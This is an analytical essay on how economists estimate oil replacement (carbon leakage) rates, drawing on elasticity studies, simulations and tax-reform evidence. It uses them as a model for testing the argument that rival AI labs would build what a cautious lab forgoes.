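# Carbon leakage and fossil-fuel substitution estimates as models for AI replacement claims

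## What do "others will produce it anyway" arguments in oil and in AI have in common?

Carbon leakage is a rise in greenhouse gas emissions in one place caused by a climate policy in another. If a country closes its oil fields, for example, producers abroad may pump more, so some of the emissions it meant to prevent happen anyway. Economists have studied the problem since at least the early 1990s and now have estimates of its size for oil. Those estimates bear on a common objection to leaving oil in the ground, that others will produce it anyway.

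People raise a similar objection in artificial intelligence (AI). When a company considers halting work on its most powerful models because of the harm they might do, the objection is that its rivals will build much the same models at about the same time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a version of this argument in its 2026 safety policy, warning that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on without strong safeguards.

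People who make either argument accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the product does harm. They predict that if one producer holds back, others will replace all of its lost output, so the producer would lose income without reducing the harm. In a stronger version of each argument, the replacement is worse than the original because the oil is dirtier or the rival lab is less careful.

British ministers made the stronger version of the argument about fuel in October 2026, when they approved Jackdaw, a gas field in the North Sea. The energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, said the field would "help minimise the UK's use of imported higher emission fuels" (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Jackdaw gas field gets green light*, 2026). About two weeks later the government announced a bill to ban new licences for oil and gas exploration in the North Sea (Mishra, *UK government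 to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences*, 2026). The bill still supports production from areas that already have a licence (Enerdata, *The UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas licences*, 2026).

A ban on licences is a supply-side climate policy, which limits the extraction of fossil fuels rather than their use. The objection Fahnbulleh raised in defence of Jackdaw applies to it too, since leaving fields unexplored might also increase imports. Reuters' *UK Approves Long-delayed Jackdaw Gas Field on Energy Security Grounds* (2026) quotes Fahnbulleh as saying that Jackdaw's gas goes to British homes and businesses, while Rosebank, a larger oil field still awaiting a decision, would mainly export. But that distinction is about who buys the fuel, and the effect on the climate depends on the total burned worldwide.

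### Forgone output and the replacement rate

Forgone output is what a producer could profitably have made but does not, because of a policy, a pledge or an exit from the business. If a field costs more to run than its oil will sell for, the owner would have closed it anyway, so a promise to close it removes no oil from the market. Similarly, a lab that cannot raise the money for its next model forgoes no output by announcing that it will not train one.

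Suppose a country stops producing 100 barrels of oil a day that it could have sold at a profit, and other producers respond by pumping 55 more. The world then burns 45 fewer barrels a day. The replacement rate, which is the share of one producer's forgone output that other producers make up, is 55 per cent. Climate economists call this the leakage rate, but they also use that term for the share of a country's emission cuts that is offset by increases elsewhere.

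A replacement rate of 0 means that other producers make up none of the forgone output, and a rate of 1, called perfect substitution, means that they make up all of it. The rate can also be negative, if other producers follow the example and cut back too. The Regulatory Review's *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution* (2021), which argues for limits on drilling, cites a study in which each ton of emissions that the United States pledged to cut drew pledges to cut more than six tons from other countries. Pledges are easier to make than cuts, so this is weak evidence that the replacement rate for actual barrels is below zero, but it is a reason not to assume that the rate must lie between 0 and 1.

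The assumption of perfect substitution has influenced policy. The same article recounts how the US federal government justified coal leasing in 2010 by arguing that other coal would replace any it declined to lease, so leasing had no effect on the climate. A federal appeals court rejected the approval and called the assumption "irrational". The article puts the replacement rate for American oil at about 50 per cent, close to the rate in the example.

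Whether a cut helps the climate also depends on the emissions intensity of the replacement fuel, meaning the greenhouse gas released per unit from extraction to burning. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, put the average for European fields at 480 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per barrel, and the average for Canada's oil sands, an unusually polluting source of heavy oil, at 650. The case about as unfavourable to restraint as these averages allow is one where Europe withdraws 100 barrels and oil sands alone supply the replacement. If every barrel is replaced (perfect substitution), emissions rise by 17 tonnes. With a replacement rate of 0.55, they fall by about 12 tonnes.

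Whether cutting production raises or lowers global emissions therefore depends on the replacement rate, which people making the stronger version of the argument tend to leave unstated. *Cancelling Jackdaw and Rosebank will increase UK emissions*, a trade-press article from Maritime Magazines, compares the emissions from producing and shipping British crude with those from producing and shipping imports. It concludes that both the UK and the world would emit less if the crude came from British fields. That follows only if imports replace every barrel that Britain does not produce. Burning the fuel accounts for about three-quarters of a typical barrel's emissions, according to Prest and colleagues, so even a modest drop in the number of barrels burned can outweigh a large difference in how cleanly companies extract the rest.

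### Why prices carry the response

Higher prices can lead foreign producers to replace some of a country's oil even if they don't intend to, or don't know that the country has cut back. The refineries that used to buy the 100 barrels still need crude, so they bid for other supplies and the world price rises. Some producers now find it worthwhile to drill wells that would have lost money at the old price, and some drivers travel less or buy a more efficient or electric car. The price stops rising when the extra production and reduced consumption together make up the 100 barrels. In the example, extra production makes up 55 barrels and reduced consumption makes up 45.

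How the gap divides depends on which side of the market is more sensitive to price. Economists measure this sensitivity with elasticities. Supply elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity producers offer when the price rises by one per cent. Demand elasticity is the same measure for the quantity buyers want, and it is normally negative. Prest and colleagues averaged published estimates for crude oil and found a supply elasticity of 0.42, from nine studies, and a demand elasticity of −0.33, from 21 studies.

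On those averages, a 10 per cent price rise would increase the oil supply by about 4.2 per cent and reduce demand by about 3.3 per cent, so producers would close about 56 per cent of the gap (4.2/7.5) and buyers would close the rest. These are long-run figures. Neither side can adjust much within a few months of a price change, because wells take time to drill and people keep their cars for years.

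Perfect substitution would require either that buyers want the same amount of oil at any price or that producers can supply any amount without the price rising. Prest and colleagues consider both conditions implausible.

A more serious case for a replacement rate near 1 concerns market power. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, sets production quotas for its members. Canada's Ecofiscal Commission's *Arguments for and against "supply-side" climate policies* raises the possibility that OPEC would answer a Canadian cut by increasing its own output by the same amount, to hold the price at its most profitable level. The price would then not rise, and consumers would have no reason to use less. Slow Boring's *The case against restricting domestic fossil fuel supply* draws the same conclusion for the United States: to the extent that the cartel fixes the world price, blocking American production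 brings no environmental benefit. The Ecofiscal Commission thought it likely that replacement would cancel most of the gain from a Canadian cut, but it called the exact size of the effect unclear. Its argument about OPEC also depends on the cartel having both the spare capacity and the wish to match every cut.

The Ecofiscal Commission notes that heavy Canadian crude needs specially equipped refineries, so a Canadian cut might raise the price of heavy Venezuelan crude and hardly affect the price of American shale oil. Over time the refineries might re-equip and switch to lighter oil, with little change in the total amount of oil used. So replacement depends on how much more other producers can make and how easily customers can switch to a different product.

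### Two kinds of carbon leakage

Climate policies can limit the use of fossil fuels or their extraction. Both cause leakage, but they move the price in opposite directions. If a country taxes petrol or sets strict fuel economy standards, its drivers buy less, the world price falls, and drivers elsewhere buy more. Industry can add to the effect, because a steel or cement maker facing costly emission rules at home may lose business to competitors in countries with laxer rules, or move its factory there. If the country instead limits extraction, the world price rises and drilling increases abroad. *Supply side climate policy in Norway* (Holtsmark, 2018) describes both price effects and points to the economist Michael Hoel's result from the 1990s that, when other countries do not fully cooperate on climate policy, the best course is to combine a tax on production with a tax on consumption.

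If a country cuts its oil consumption and extraction by the same number of barrels, the world price stays the same, so foreign drivers have no reason to burn more and foreign companies have no reason to drill more. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest, 2022) makes this argument and also points out that critics often raise leakage against limits on extraction but seldom against limits on use, although economic theory gives no ground for treating them differently. This is a reason for some caution when people present "others will do it anyway" as a special weakness of one policy.

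A lab that stops training models resembles a country that limits extraction. Both reduce supply while their customers' demand remains, and the open question is how much more their rivals will supply. Limits on fuel use also have counterparts in AI. If one country barred its hospitals from using AI systems, some of the computing capacity they had used would become available to users elsewhere, and a strict national law on AI development might push labs to relocate, much as factories do. But these predictions differ from a company's claim that others would build the model anyway, and evidence for one does not support the others.

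### What a lab's exit would withdraw

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They depend mainly on computing capacity, skilled people and capital. Computing capacity means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them, which labs use both to train models and to serve them to customers. The skilled people are the researchers and engineers who design and carry out the training. Capital pays for the chips and salaries, often long before a model brings in any revenue.

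Replacement can happen differently in AI than in oil. When a country closes an oil field, no competitor can pump the oil left in it, but when an AI lab closes, rivals can rent its data centres and hire its researchers, and investors can put their money into another company. Rivals might also have trained their next models on the same schedule even if the lab had stayed open, in which case the price of AI services would have little to do with their decision. It is hard to guess from these possibilities alone how much of the lab's contribution would reappear elsewhere. For example, a rival with plenty of chips but few good ideas would gain a lot from the researchers and little from the data centres.

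The stronger version of the AI argument, that a careful lab's exit could make the world less safe, also depends on risk intensity, the risk of serious harm added per unit of frontier capability a developer produces. This is the counterpart of emissions intensity. Exit could increase total risk if rivals replaced most of the lab's output at a much higher risk intensity. If they replaced only half of it, their risk intensity would have to be more than twice the lab's for its exit to do net harm. The same arithmetic applies to barrels of oil. Without a replacement rate, the argument leaves open whether exit would do net harm.

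In oil, officials have begun to ask for evidence. In September 2025 the UK government (2025) reminded Jackdaw's developer that claims of replacement "need to be evidenced". A developer who makes such a claim should show that the project's output would replace international supplies coming into the UK, and that nobody else wants the supplies it displaces. The last condition is hard to meet because a seller can usually find another buyer for a cargo Britain no longer needs by lowering the price a little.

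AI companies seldom put a figure on the claim that others would build the same AI anyway. The difficulty of observing substitution directly does not excuse them, since oil economists face it too. Prest and colleagues point out that if a well in New Mexico closes and a producer elsewhere in the world pumps half a barrel more in response, nobody can trace the connection, so estimates have to come from models of the whole market. Does an estimate exist for AI, and if not, could one be made?

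## How do economists calculate how much forgone oil others replace?

For oil, economists can work out the replacement rate in a few lines of algebra. Prest and colleagues set out the steps in a working paper of April 2023, which they updated in March 2024, and the journal *Energy Economics* published a version in 2024. They had a practical reason. Some investors have proposed buying oil wells in order to shut them, then selling carbon credits for the emissions avoided, and nobody can value such a credit without knowing how much of the oil will come from somewhere else. (Prest and Fell acknowledge the support of Onyx Transition for the work.)

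### From one withdrawn barrel to a formula

The calculation starts from the condition that the market clears, meaning that producers sell as much oil as buyers want at the going price. Write S(p) for the amount that all the world's producers would supply at a price p, and D(p) for the amount that all its buyers would want. Then:

S(p) = D(p)

Now suppose that someone permanently retires q barrels that would have made a profit. Whatever the price, q fewer barrels are on offer:

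S(p) − q = D(p)

At the old price, buyers want more oil than producers are offering, so the price has to rise. How far it rises depends on how strongly each side responds. Let S′ be the number of extra barrels that producers offer when the price goes up by one dollar, and D′ the change in the number that buyers want, which is negative. Each dollar then closes S′ − D′ barrels of the gap (subtracting a negative number adds to the total), so retiring one barrel raises the price by:

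1 / (S′ − D′)

Multiplying that price rise by S′ gives the extra production it brings out, which is the replacement rate, L:

L = S′ / (S′ − D′)

Suppose the world produces and uses 100 million barrels a day at $80 each. With the average elasticities that Prest and colleagues took from the literature (0.42 for supply and −0.33 for demand), each one-dollar price increase leads producers to supply 525,000 more barrels a day and buyers to use 412,500 fewer. If a country stops producing a million barrels a day, the price must rise by about $1.07 to close the gap. Producers elsewhere then add 560,000 barrels a day, and buyers use 440,000 fewer.

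Published studies usually report elasticities rather than barrels per dollar, so the last step is a conversion. S′ equals the supply elasticity times total output divided by the price, and D′ equals the demand elasticity times the same quantity. Output and price therefore cancel, which leaves:

L = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity − demand elasticity)

Because of this cancelling, the rate depends only on how strongly producers respond to price compared with buyers, not directly on the size of the oil market or the price of a barrel. If both elasticities doubled, the price would rise half as much, but the split between new production and reduced consumption would stay the same.

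The formula includes every producer's response, even that of the producer that withdrew the oil. If a country closes one field but lets its others expand, they may replace some of the lost oil because they earn the higher price too. The formula is meant for small withdrawals. A very large one could raise the price to a level where producers and buyers respond differently, and the elasticities measured at today's price would no longer apply.

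Prest and colleagues need only assume that oil supply rises and demand falls as the price goes up, so their method does not require a competitive market. This does not fully answer the argument that OPEC would replace any forgone oil to hold the price steady. In the formula, this behavior would appear as an infinite supply elasticity, and averages from past studies would reflect it only if OPEC had behaved that way in the years studied. The paper cites a 2019 estimate that OPEC is about twice as responsive to price as the average producer, which is far from infinite, but the estimate covers only the short run.

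### What different elasticities imply

The averages above give a replacement rate of 56 per cent, but an older pair of elasticities gives a lower one. In 2014 Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus, of the Stockholm Environment Institute, estimated the effect of Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline for crude from Canada's oil sands. According to Davis (2014), they found that each extra barrel produced would increase world consumption by 0.6 barrels. The formula works for added barrels as well as withdrawn ones, so the other 0.4 barrels would displace oil from elsewhere, a replacement rate of 40 per cent.

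Erickson and Lazarus used a supply elasticity of 0.13, which *What is the effect of EU's fuel-tax cuts on Russia's oil income?* (2022) also uses for its long-run scenario. For consumption to rise by 0.6 barrels, the demand elasticity must then be about −0.2.

| Elasticities | Supply | Demand | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in Prest and colleagues | 0.42 | −0.33 | 56% |
| Keystone XL estimate | 0.13 | −0.20 | 39% |
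| Least responsive supply and most responsive demand in Prest and colleagues | 0.25 | −0.53 | 32% |
| Most responsive supply and least responsive demand in Prest and colleagues | 0.55 | −0.12 | 82% |

Both elasticities need to describe the same market over the same period. Combining the Keystone supply figure with the average demand figure from Prest and colleagues would give a rate of 28 per cent, and the opposite combination would give 68 per cent. An analyst could get quite close to a desired answer by choosing the two numbers separately.

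The rate is 0 if producers do not respond to price at all, or if buyers would switch away from oil entirely at the slightest price increase. It is 1 if buyers do not respond to price, or if supply is unlimited at one price. Prest and colleagues find all four conditions implausible. Unresponsive buyers would have to ignore every alternative, including electric cars, more efficient engines and working from home, and so would the factories and households that use oil for chemicals and heating. If supply were unlimited at one price, changes in demand would never change the price of oil, which contradicts the experience of anyone who has bought petrol for a few years.

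Near-perfect substitution is also hard to reach. A replacement rate of 95 per cent would require producers to be 19 times as responsive to price as buyers. At the average demand elasticity, that means a supply elasticity of about 6.3, more than ten times the highest of the nine supply estimates.

### Why the withdrawn barrel must have been profitable

The derivation assumes that the retired barrel would otherwise have been produced, since if not, there is nothing for other producers to replace. This is easy to assume in the algebra but may not hold in practice, because an owner selling carbon credits would find it cheapest to retire wells that were about to close.

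The same problem arises in reverse when a project adds oil. In their reply to a critic, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) estimated that Keystone XL would add 0 to 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, depending on how much extra oil-sands production the pipeline would cause. At the bottom of that range, producers would have found another route to market, so the pipeline would add no oil. They acknowledged "deep uncertainties" in such assessments, and the width of the range shows that the replacement rate may not be the largest of them. Resources for the Future's *How Much Would Expanding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Carbon Emissions?*, which builds on the work of Prest and colleagues, has to estimate how much drilling a lease sale would cause, and how much oil would result, before it can calculate replacement.

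### Choosing the elasticities

Prest and colleagues offer four principles for choosing the numbers that go into the formula, covering geography, time, the credibility of the studies, and how often to revise the numbers.

They recommend using global elasticities, because crude oil trades on a world market and the replacement can come from anywhere. An American supply elasticity would probably overstate the world's, because the growth of shale drilling made American supply unusually responsive to price. However, their demand estimates include some for single countries that use a lot of oil, because a strictly global list would have been shorter.

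Economists recommend long-run elasticities because short-run ones can make a withdrawal look far more effective than it is. *What is the effect of EU's fuel-tax cuts on Russia's oil income?* assumes that producers cannot respond within about six months. That makes both the supply elasticity and the replacement rate 0, but only for the period before anyone has had time to drill. Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* that existing conventional wells did not respond to tax changes but exploration did, so much of the replacement probably arrives years later. Late replacement still matters for the climate because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time.

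The long-run replacement rate need not be higher than the short-run one, because buyers, like producers, respond more when they have longer to adjust. Prest and colleagues repeated the derivation for a market that lasts many years and in which owners can store oil, and got the same formula, with each elasticity now an average over the whole period. The averages give somewhat more weight to earlier years if the price of oil rises at the rate of interest.

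They prefer recent studies with better statistical methods but advise a "light touch" in throwing out estimates that look wrong. They suggest that a panel of experts should ideally agree on the sources. Their own review began with more than 29 studies of demand. They dropped those that covered only the very short run and took one central figure from each of the remaining 24. Twelve of the 21 estimates they finally used are for petrol rather than crude oil. They halved these because drivers respond to the pump price, and crude makes up only about half of it, so a 10 per cent rise in crude raises the price of petrol by only about 5 per cent.

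Prest and colleagues suggest reviewing the figures at least every five years, the interval that the US National Academies recommended in 2017 for official estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. A large change in the market could justify an earlier review, though it would not necessarily change the replacement rate. If electric cars became much cheaper, for instance, drivers could give up petrol more easily, which would lower the rate. But the world would also need less oil, and the price might settle at a level where more producers were barely profitable and so more responsive to price changes, which would raise the rate. Prest and colleagues do not try to predict which effect would be larger.

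### If every barrel is eventually extracted

An older theory implies that nobody replaces forgone oil in the long run. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling modelled a mine or oil deposit as a fixed stock whose owner decides when to sell it. An owner who expects the profit on a barrel to grow faster than money in the bank does better by waiting, and otherwise does better by selling now. In most versions of the model, owners eventually extract everything, so they have no extra oil to replace what someone else leaves in the ground.

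Suppose the world has 1,000 barrels left and one country permanently leaves 100 of them in the ground. The price rises and the other owners sell sooner, but they still have only 900 barrels to sell. Once those are gone, the world has burned 100 fewer barrels than it otherwise would have, so the long-run replacement rate is 0.

Prest and colleagues reject this view, though it would support limits on extraction. They cite several reviews that found little evidence that resource owners behave as the model predicts. They also think it unrealistic that people will eventually extract all the oil, given how policy and technology are developing. If cheap alternatives make some deposits worthless, a higher oil price would bring more of them into production, as in the ordinary formula. Even if Hotelling were right, the other owners would pump faster at first, and temperatures would rise sooner.

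Depletion might still matter to a lesser degree, because some of the extra oil that producers pump after a withdrawal may come from low-cost deposits they would have drained later anyway. A rate measured over a decade would then overstate the permanent replacement. Ahlvik and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out this depletion.

### From barrels to emissions

A replacement rate counts barrels, and barrels differ in how much greenhouse gas they cause. Prest and colleagues therefore add a second equation, for the effect of withdrawing one barrel:

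change in emissions = −(emissions intensity of the withdrawn barrel) + L × (emissions intensity of its replacement)

An average barrel from Canada's oil sands causes roughly 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. If one such barrel is not produced, and other producers replace half of it with oil that causes 550 kilograms a barrel, emissions change by −650 + 0.5 × 550 = −375 kilograms. Of that reduction, 325 kilograms come from the half barrel that nobody burns, and 50 come from replacing the other half with cleaner oil.

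If the intensities were reversed, with 550 kilograms for the withdrawn oil and 650 for its replacement, emissions would rise only at replacement rates above 550/650, or about 85 per cent.

The intensity of the replacement is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. In principle it is an average over all producers, weighted by how much output each would add when the price rises. A small shale company with many half-planned wells may therefore have a large weight, while a huge field already pumping at full capacity has none. Economists usually cannot observe how much each producer would add, so Prest and colleagues assume by default that replacement comes from all fields in proportion to their current output.

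They find that this makes little difference except at the extremes, since most of a barrel's emissions come from burning it, and that part varies little from field to field. The period over which methane is counted matters more, because methane warms the planet strongly but breaks down within a decade or so, so it counts for more over 20 years than over 100. Over 100 years, oil from the Permian Basin, the big shale region in Texas and New Mexico, has the world's average intensity of 520 kilograms per barrel. Over 20 years, its intensity rises to 680, almost as high as that of the oil sands (690).

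The equation also assumes that buyers who give up oil use nothing in its place. That was a fair approximation when drivers had few alternatives to petrol. But an electric car still causes emissions if its electricity comes from a gas or coal plant, and Prest and colleagues estimate these at a quarter to a third of a petrol car's over the same distance. If half of the reduced consumption in the example above came from people switching to electric cars, and those cars caused 170 kilograms of emissions for each barrel of oil saved, the switch would add about 43 kilograms and shrink the net fall from 375 to about 332. However, the availability of electric cars would also make demand more responsive, which would lower the replacement rate. Prest and colleagues expect this second effect to be larger.

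The calculation does not include natural gas. When gas becomes scarcer, some power stations burn more coal, and a model of the oil market does not cover that switch. The 56 per cent figure therefore cannot be applied directly to a gas field such as Jackdaw.

### The simulations

Because the inputs are uncertain, Prest and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs picked at random from a plausible range. They calculated the replacement rate 10,000 times, each time putting one of the nine supply estimates and one of the 21 demand estimates into the formula. The average rate was 56.9 per cent. When they drew instead from bell-shaped distributions with the same averages and spreads, it was 56.7 per cent.

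The emissions data came from the Oil Climate Index plus Gas, a dataset from the research organisation RMI that covers 586 oil and gas fields and about two-thirds of world supply. Each simulation removed a barrel from one field and replaced it with a barrel from another, with larger fields more likely to be chosen. Field sizes were approximate because the dataset gives output only in five broad bands.

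They repeated this for nine categories of withdrawn oil, such as light oil, heavy oil and Canadian oil sands, and for 17 categories of replacement, which also included OPEC and several world regions. They ran 10,000 draws for each of the 153 combinations, or 1.53 million simulations in total.

When both the withdrawn barrel and its replacement could come from any field, withdrawing a barrel cut net emissions by 220 kilograms on average, about 43 per cent of an average barrel's emissions. Ninety-five per cent of the results fell between 30 and 450 kilograms. For a barrel withdrawn from the oil sands, the average reduction was 350 kilograms if the replacement could come from anywhere and 280 if it came from other oil sands. In most categories, the net reduction was roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the withdrawn barrel's gross emissions. Net emissions fell in 98.68 per cent of all simulations.

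The near certainty suggested by that last figure depends heavily on the simulations' inputs. No pair of the elasticities can produce a replacement rate above 82 per cent. At that rate, withdrawing an average barrel, which causes 520 kilograms of emissions, increases total emissions only if a barrel of the replacement oil causes more than about 630 kilograms, close to the oil sands average. A net increase therefore required an unlikely combination of inputs. This happened most clearly when oil sands alone replaced light oil, which Prest and colleagues consider implausible. They also made such combinations more likely than necessary by having a single random field supply all the replacement oil. When they used each category's average intensity instead, emissions fell in more than 99.9 per cent of cases.

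A more serious reservation is that the simulations exclude three demand elasticities judged implausible, −0.04, −0.05 and −1.21. Putting them back would hardly change the average, moving it from −0.33 to −0.35. But the two smallest would give replacement rates of between 83 and 93 per cent, depending on the supply elasticity, and each of the 24 estimates would come up in about one draw in 24. The share of simulations in which emissions rise would probably increase somewhat. No estimate in the list would produce a replacement rate of 100 per cent, so the exclusion affects how confident one can be about dirtier replacements but does not support the claim of perfect substitution.

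The average supply elasticity rests on only nine estimates, some of them from simulation models rather than data on how producers behaved. The economist Stephen Brown is an author of four of the nine. Leaving those four out lowers the average from 0.42 to 0.37 and the replacement rate from 56 to 53 per cent, so the central estimate does not depend much on his work. Because the nine supply and 21 demand estimates make only 189 possible pairs, drawing from them 10,000 times mostly shows how far the existing studies disagree, and cannot correct an error they share.

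## How large are the estimates for fossil fuels, and why do they differ?

Estimates of how much forgone oil other producers replace range from 16 to 82 per cent, and both figures come from the same study. Ahlvik and colleagues, whose paper the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted in 2026, measured how oil companies reacted to real tax changes and used the results in a model of the world oil market. The leakage figures are therefore predictions based partly on what companies did, but they also depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the tax data.

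### How companies responded to 84 tax changes

Many governments take a share of the revenue from each barrel, whatever it cost to produce. For a company, a rise in that share is much like a fall in the oil price. Ahlvik and colleagues collected 84 changes in such taxes between 2000 and 2019. Of these, 54 were increases, and the average change was about five percentage points. They combined the tax changes with data from the consultancy Rystad Energy on exploration, discoveries and output, covering 98 per cent of world oil production.

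Ahlvik and colleagues use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that a policy affected with the change over the same period in places that it did not. Suppose a company explores in two countries and one raises its tax. If the company then cuts exploration by 10 per cent there and by 4 per cent in the other country, the method attributes the extra 6 percentage points to the tax. A slump in the oil price or a shortage of cash would have affected the company's plans in both countries, so it cannot explain the gap. The comparison could still mislead if governments tended to raise taxes where exploration was already declining, but the researchers found no sign of different trends before the reforms.

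For every percentage point added to the tax, companies spent 2.6 per cent less on exploration and discovered about 4.3 per cent less oil. The effect on exploration grew from 2.2 per cent in the first five years to 4.1 per cent later. A 1 per cent fall in the price companies keep after tax reduced exploration by 1.96 per cent. This elasticity has a wide margin of error (roughly 1 to 2.9) and is higher than most earlier estimates, possibly because companies expect a tax change to last longer than a swing in the oil price.

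Existing wells were much less sensitive to tax changes, which had no measurable effect on output from conventional fields that companies had already discovered. Output from shale and other unconventional fields did rise, by about 8 per cent for each extra dollar per barrel that companies kept. That estimate rests on 863 observations, compared with more than 21,000 for conventional fields.

Companies might have moved their exploration to countries with lower taxes. Ahlvik and colleagues tested this by checking whether a company explored more in one country when its taxes rose in others, and found that it did not. They expected shifting to be strongest among companies active in only one or two countries, but had too little data on those companies to tell.

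This result does not rule out leakage, because the test covers only companies moving their own budgets from one country to another. When leakage works through the oil price, the extra drilling may come from companies that never operated in the country that raised its tax. A higher world price also affects every country at once, so a comparison between countries cannot detect its effect. Ahlvik and colleagues therefore needed a model to estimate leakage.

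### From company behaviour to leakage

The model by Ahlvik and colleagues contains 26,740 oil fields and calculates the price that balances supply and demand in each year from 2020 to 2100. Companies in the model develop a field if the price after tax covers its cost, and they adjust exploration and shale output as companies did after actual tax reforms. The researchers then added 20 percentage points to the tax on oil production, first worldwide and then only in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that produces 30 per cent of the world's oil.

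When only the OECD forgoes oil production, producers elsewhere replace 16 to 37 per cent of the lost oil in the first five years, 41 to 70 per cent in 2050 and 58 to 82 per cent in 2100. The lower figures assume a demand elasticity of −0.5 and the higher ones −0.2. Leakage starts low because only unconventional producers can respond quickly, and the OECD countries have most of the unconventional oil. Later, the higher oil price funds exploration in other countries, and the new fields begin to produce.

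Over the whole period, producers elsewhere offset 47 to 73 per cent of the OECD's cuts. Emissions still fall by 54 to 107 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about two-thirds of what the worldwide tax would achieve.

The long-range figures extrapolate reactions observed over at most 20 years to the end of the century, using a fixed demand curve. Ahlvik and colleagues think buyers will probably find more substitutes for oil than the model allows, which would lower leakage. But if companies saw the past tax changes as temporary, they may have reacted less than they would to a permanent change, in which case the model would understate how much producers outside the OECD would expand.

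The exploration elasticity of 1.96 is not a supply elasticity, because discoveries take years to reach the market and companies leave some undeveloped. Using it as one in the replacement formula, with the average demand elasticity of −0.33, would give a rate of 86 per cent.

### Norway, a pipeline and American public land

Other estimates start with a single producer or project. In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (2014; published in *The Energy Journal* in 2017), Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues asked whether Norway could reduce global emissions more cheaply by using less oil or by extracting less. Their model covers the world markets for oil, coal and gas, uses long-run elasticities from earlier studies, and assumes that OPEC sets its output to maximize profit.

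In their main case, Norway leaves in the ground oil that would release one tonne of carbon dioxide when burned. Other producers supply more oil, which releases 0.55 tonnes, and people who switch from oil to coal and gas add another 0.09. After a small correction for emissions from extraction, the net reduction is 0.35 tonnes. The replacement rate for oil is therefore 55 per cent, but about 65 per cent of the climate benefit is lost.

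Fæhn and colleagues also tested the objection that OPEC would make up any cut. If OPEC acted like an ordinary competitor instead of maximising its profit, the net reduction would be 0.38 tonnes, close to the main case. The reduction would rise to 0.49 tonnes if OPEC kept its output fixed, and would be practically zero if it defended a fixed price. So the objection holds if OPEC has a price target, but market power alone does not lead to full replacement. Holtsmark notes that other economists have found larger OPEC reactions to European limits on demand, so the question remains open.

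The estimate for the Keystone XL pipeline depends heavily on the expected oil price. Erickson and Lazarus took their supply elasticity from a curve that ranks the world's oil by production cost. They used the point that matches forecast consumption for 2020, where the price was $101 a barrel and the elasticity was 0.13. Michael Levi objected that another point on the curve could give a very different answer.

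In *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either*, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) accepted that the supply elasticity would be about 0.85 at $65 to $75 a barrel. With their demand elasticity of −0.2, that raises the replacement rate from 39 to 81 per cent and cuts the pipeline's maximum addition to emissions from 110 to 54 million tonnes a year. The maximum falls by only about half because oil-sands crude is dirtier than the oil it displaces, so a barrel that displaces another still adds some emissions. Oil sold for well under $101 in most of the following years, so the higher replacement rate may have been the better forecast.

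Erickson and Lazarus later studied oil on US federal land and, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2018), concluded that each barrel left undeveloped would reduce world consumption by half a barrel. Resources for the Future used a rate of 57 per cent for federal land, but took it from Prest and colleagues' review of published elasticities, so it is not separate evidence.

The Resources for the Future analysis is more informative about how much production is lost when leasing stops. It estimates from past lease sales and drilling that leasing 10 per cent more land eventually increases drilling by 3 per cent. At that rate, doubling the area leased would increase drilling by less than a quarter, partly because companies already hold leases they have not yet drilled. An agency that stops leasing therefore withholds much less oil than the area of land suggests, even before other producers replace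 any of it.

### Why the figures disagree

The table lists the estimates with the elasticities behind them. Ahlvik and colleagues do not report a single supply elasticity, so the table gives the one that would produce their leakage rates in the simple formula. This value is only a rough guide because the supply response in their model changes over time.

| Estimate | Oil concerned | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Replacement rate |
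|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlvik and colleagues, first five years | OECD | about 0.1 | −0.5 to −0.2 | 16–37% |
| Ahlvik and colleagues, 2100 | OECD | about 0.7 to 0.9 | −0.5 to −0.2 | 58–82% |
| Fæhn and colleagues | Norway | 0.5 | −0.5 | 55% |
| Lazarus and Erickson, oil at $101 | Keystone XL | 0.13 | −0.2 | 39% |
| Lazarus and Erickson, oil at $65–75 | Keystone XL | 0.85 | −0.2 | 81% |
| Resources for the Future | US federal land | 0.42 | −0.33 | 57% |

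Changing the price elasticity of demand from −0.2 to −0.5 moves the cumulative leakage rate in Ahlvik and colleagues' model by 26 percentage points. They do not try to settle which value is right. That would be hard, because the long-run estimates in Fæhn and colleagues' review include one of about −0.01 for oil and one of −0.84 for petrol, which is the average from an analysis of 43 studies. The difference between crude oil and petrol prices explains only part of that gap.

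Ahlvik and colleagues' low rates for the first five years are less certain than they appear, because the model assumes that buyers respond as much to price in the first year as in the eightieth. In practice buyers respond much less at first, as Prest notes in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future. If the demand elasticity were only −0.05 at first, a supply elasticity of 0.1 would give a replacement rate of 67 per cent. Leakage might then be high in the early years too, although little oil would have been withheld by that point.

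Estimates of how much withheld oil other producers would replace would be close to zero if based on existing conventional wells, and large if based on exploration. The distinction also matters for the country restricting its own output. Most of the oil from US federal land comes from large offshore fields that, once built, keep pumping almost regardless of price, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute. Refusing to permit a new field therefore prevents decades of output, while a modest tax on an existing field may not reduce output at all.

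When more producers hold back oil together, fewer remain to replace it, so the replacement rate falls. If members keep to their limits whatever the price, and outsiders are as responsive as the average producer, the average elasticities of supply (0.42) and demand (−0.33) imply a replacement rate of about 55 per cent for a country with 2 per cent of world output, such as Norway. The rate is 47 per cent for a group with 30 per cent of output, like the OECD, and 34 per cent for one with 60 per cent. It reaches zero only when every producer takes part.

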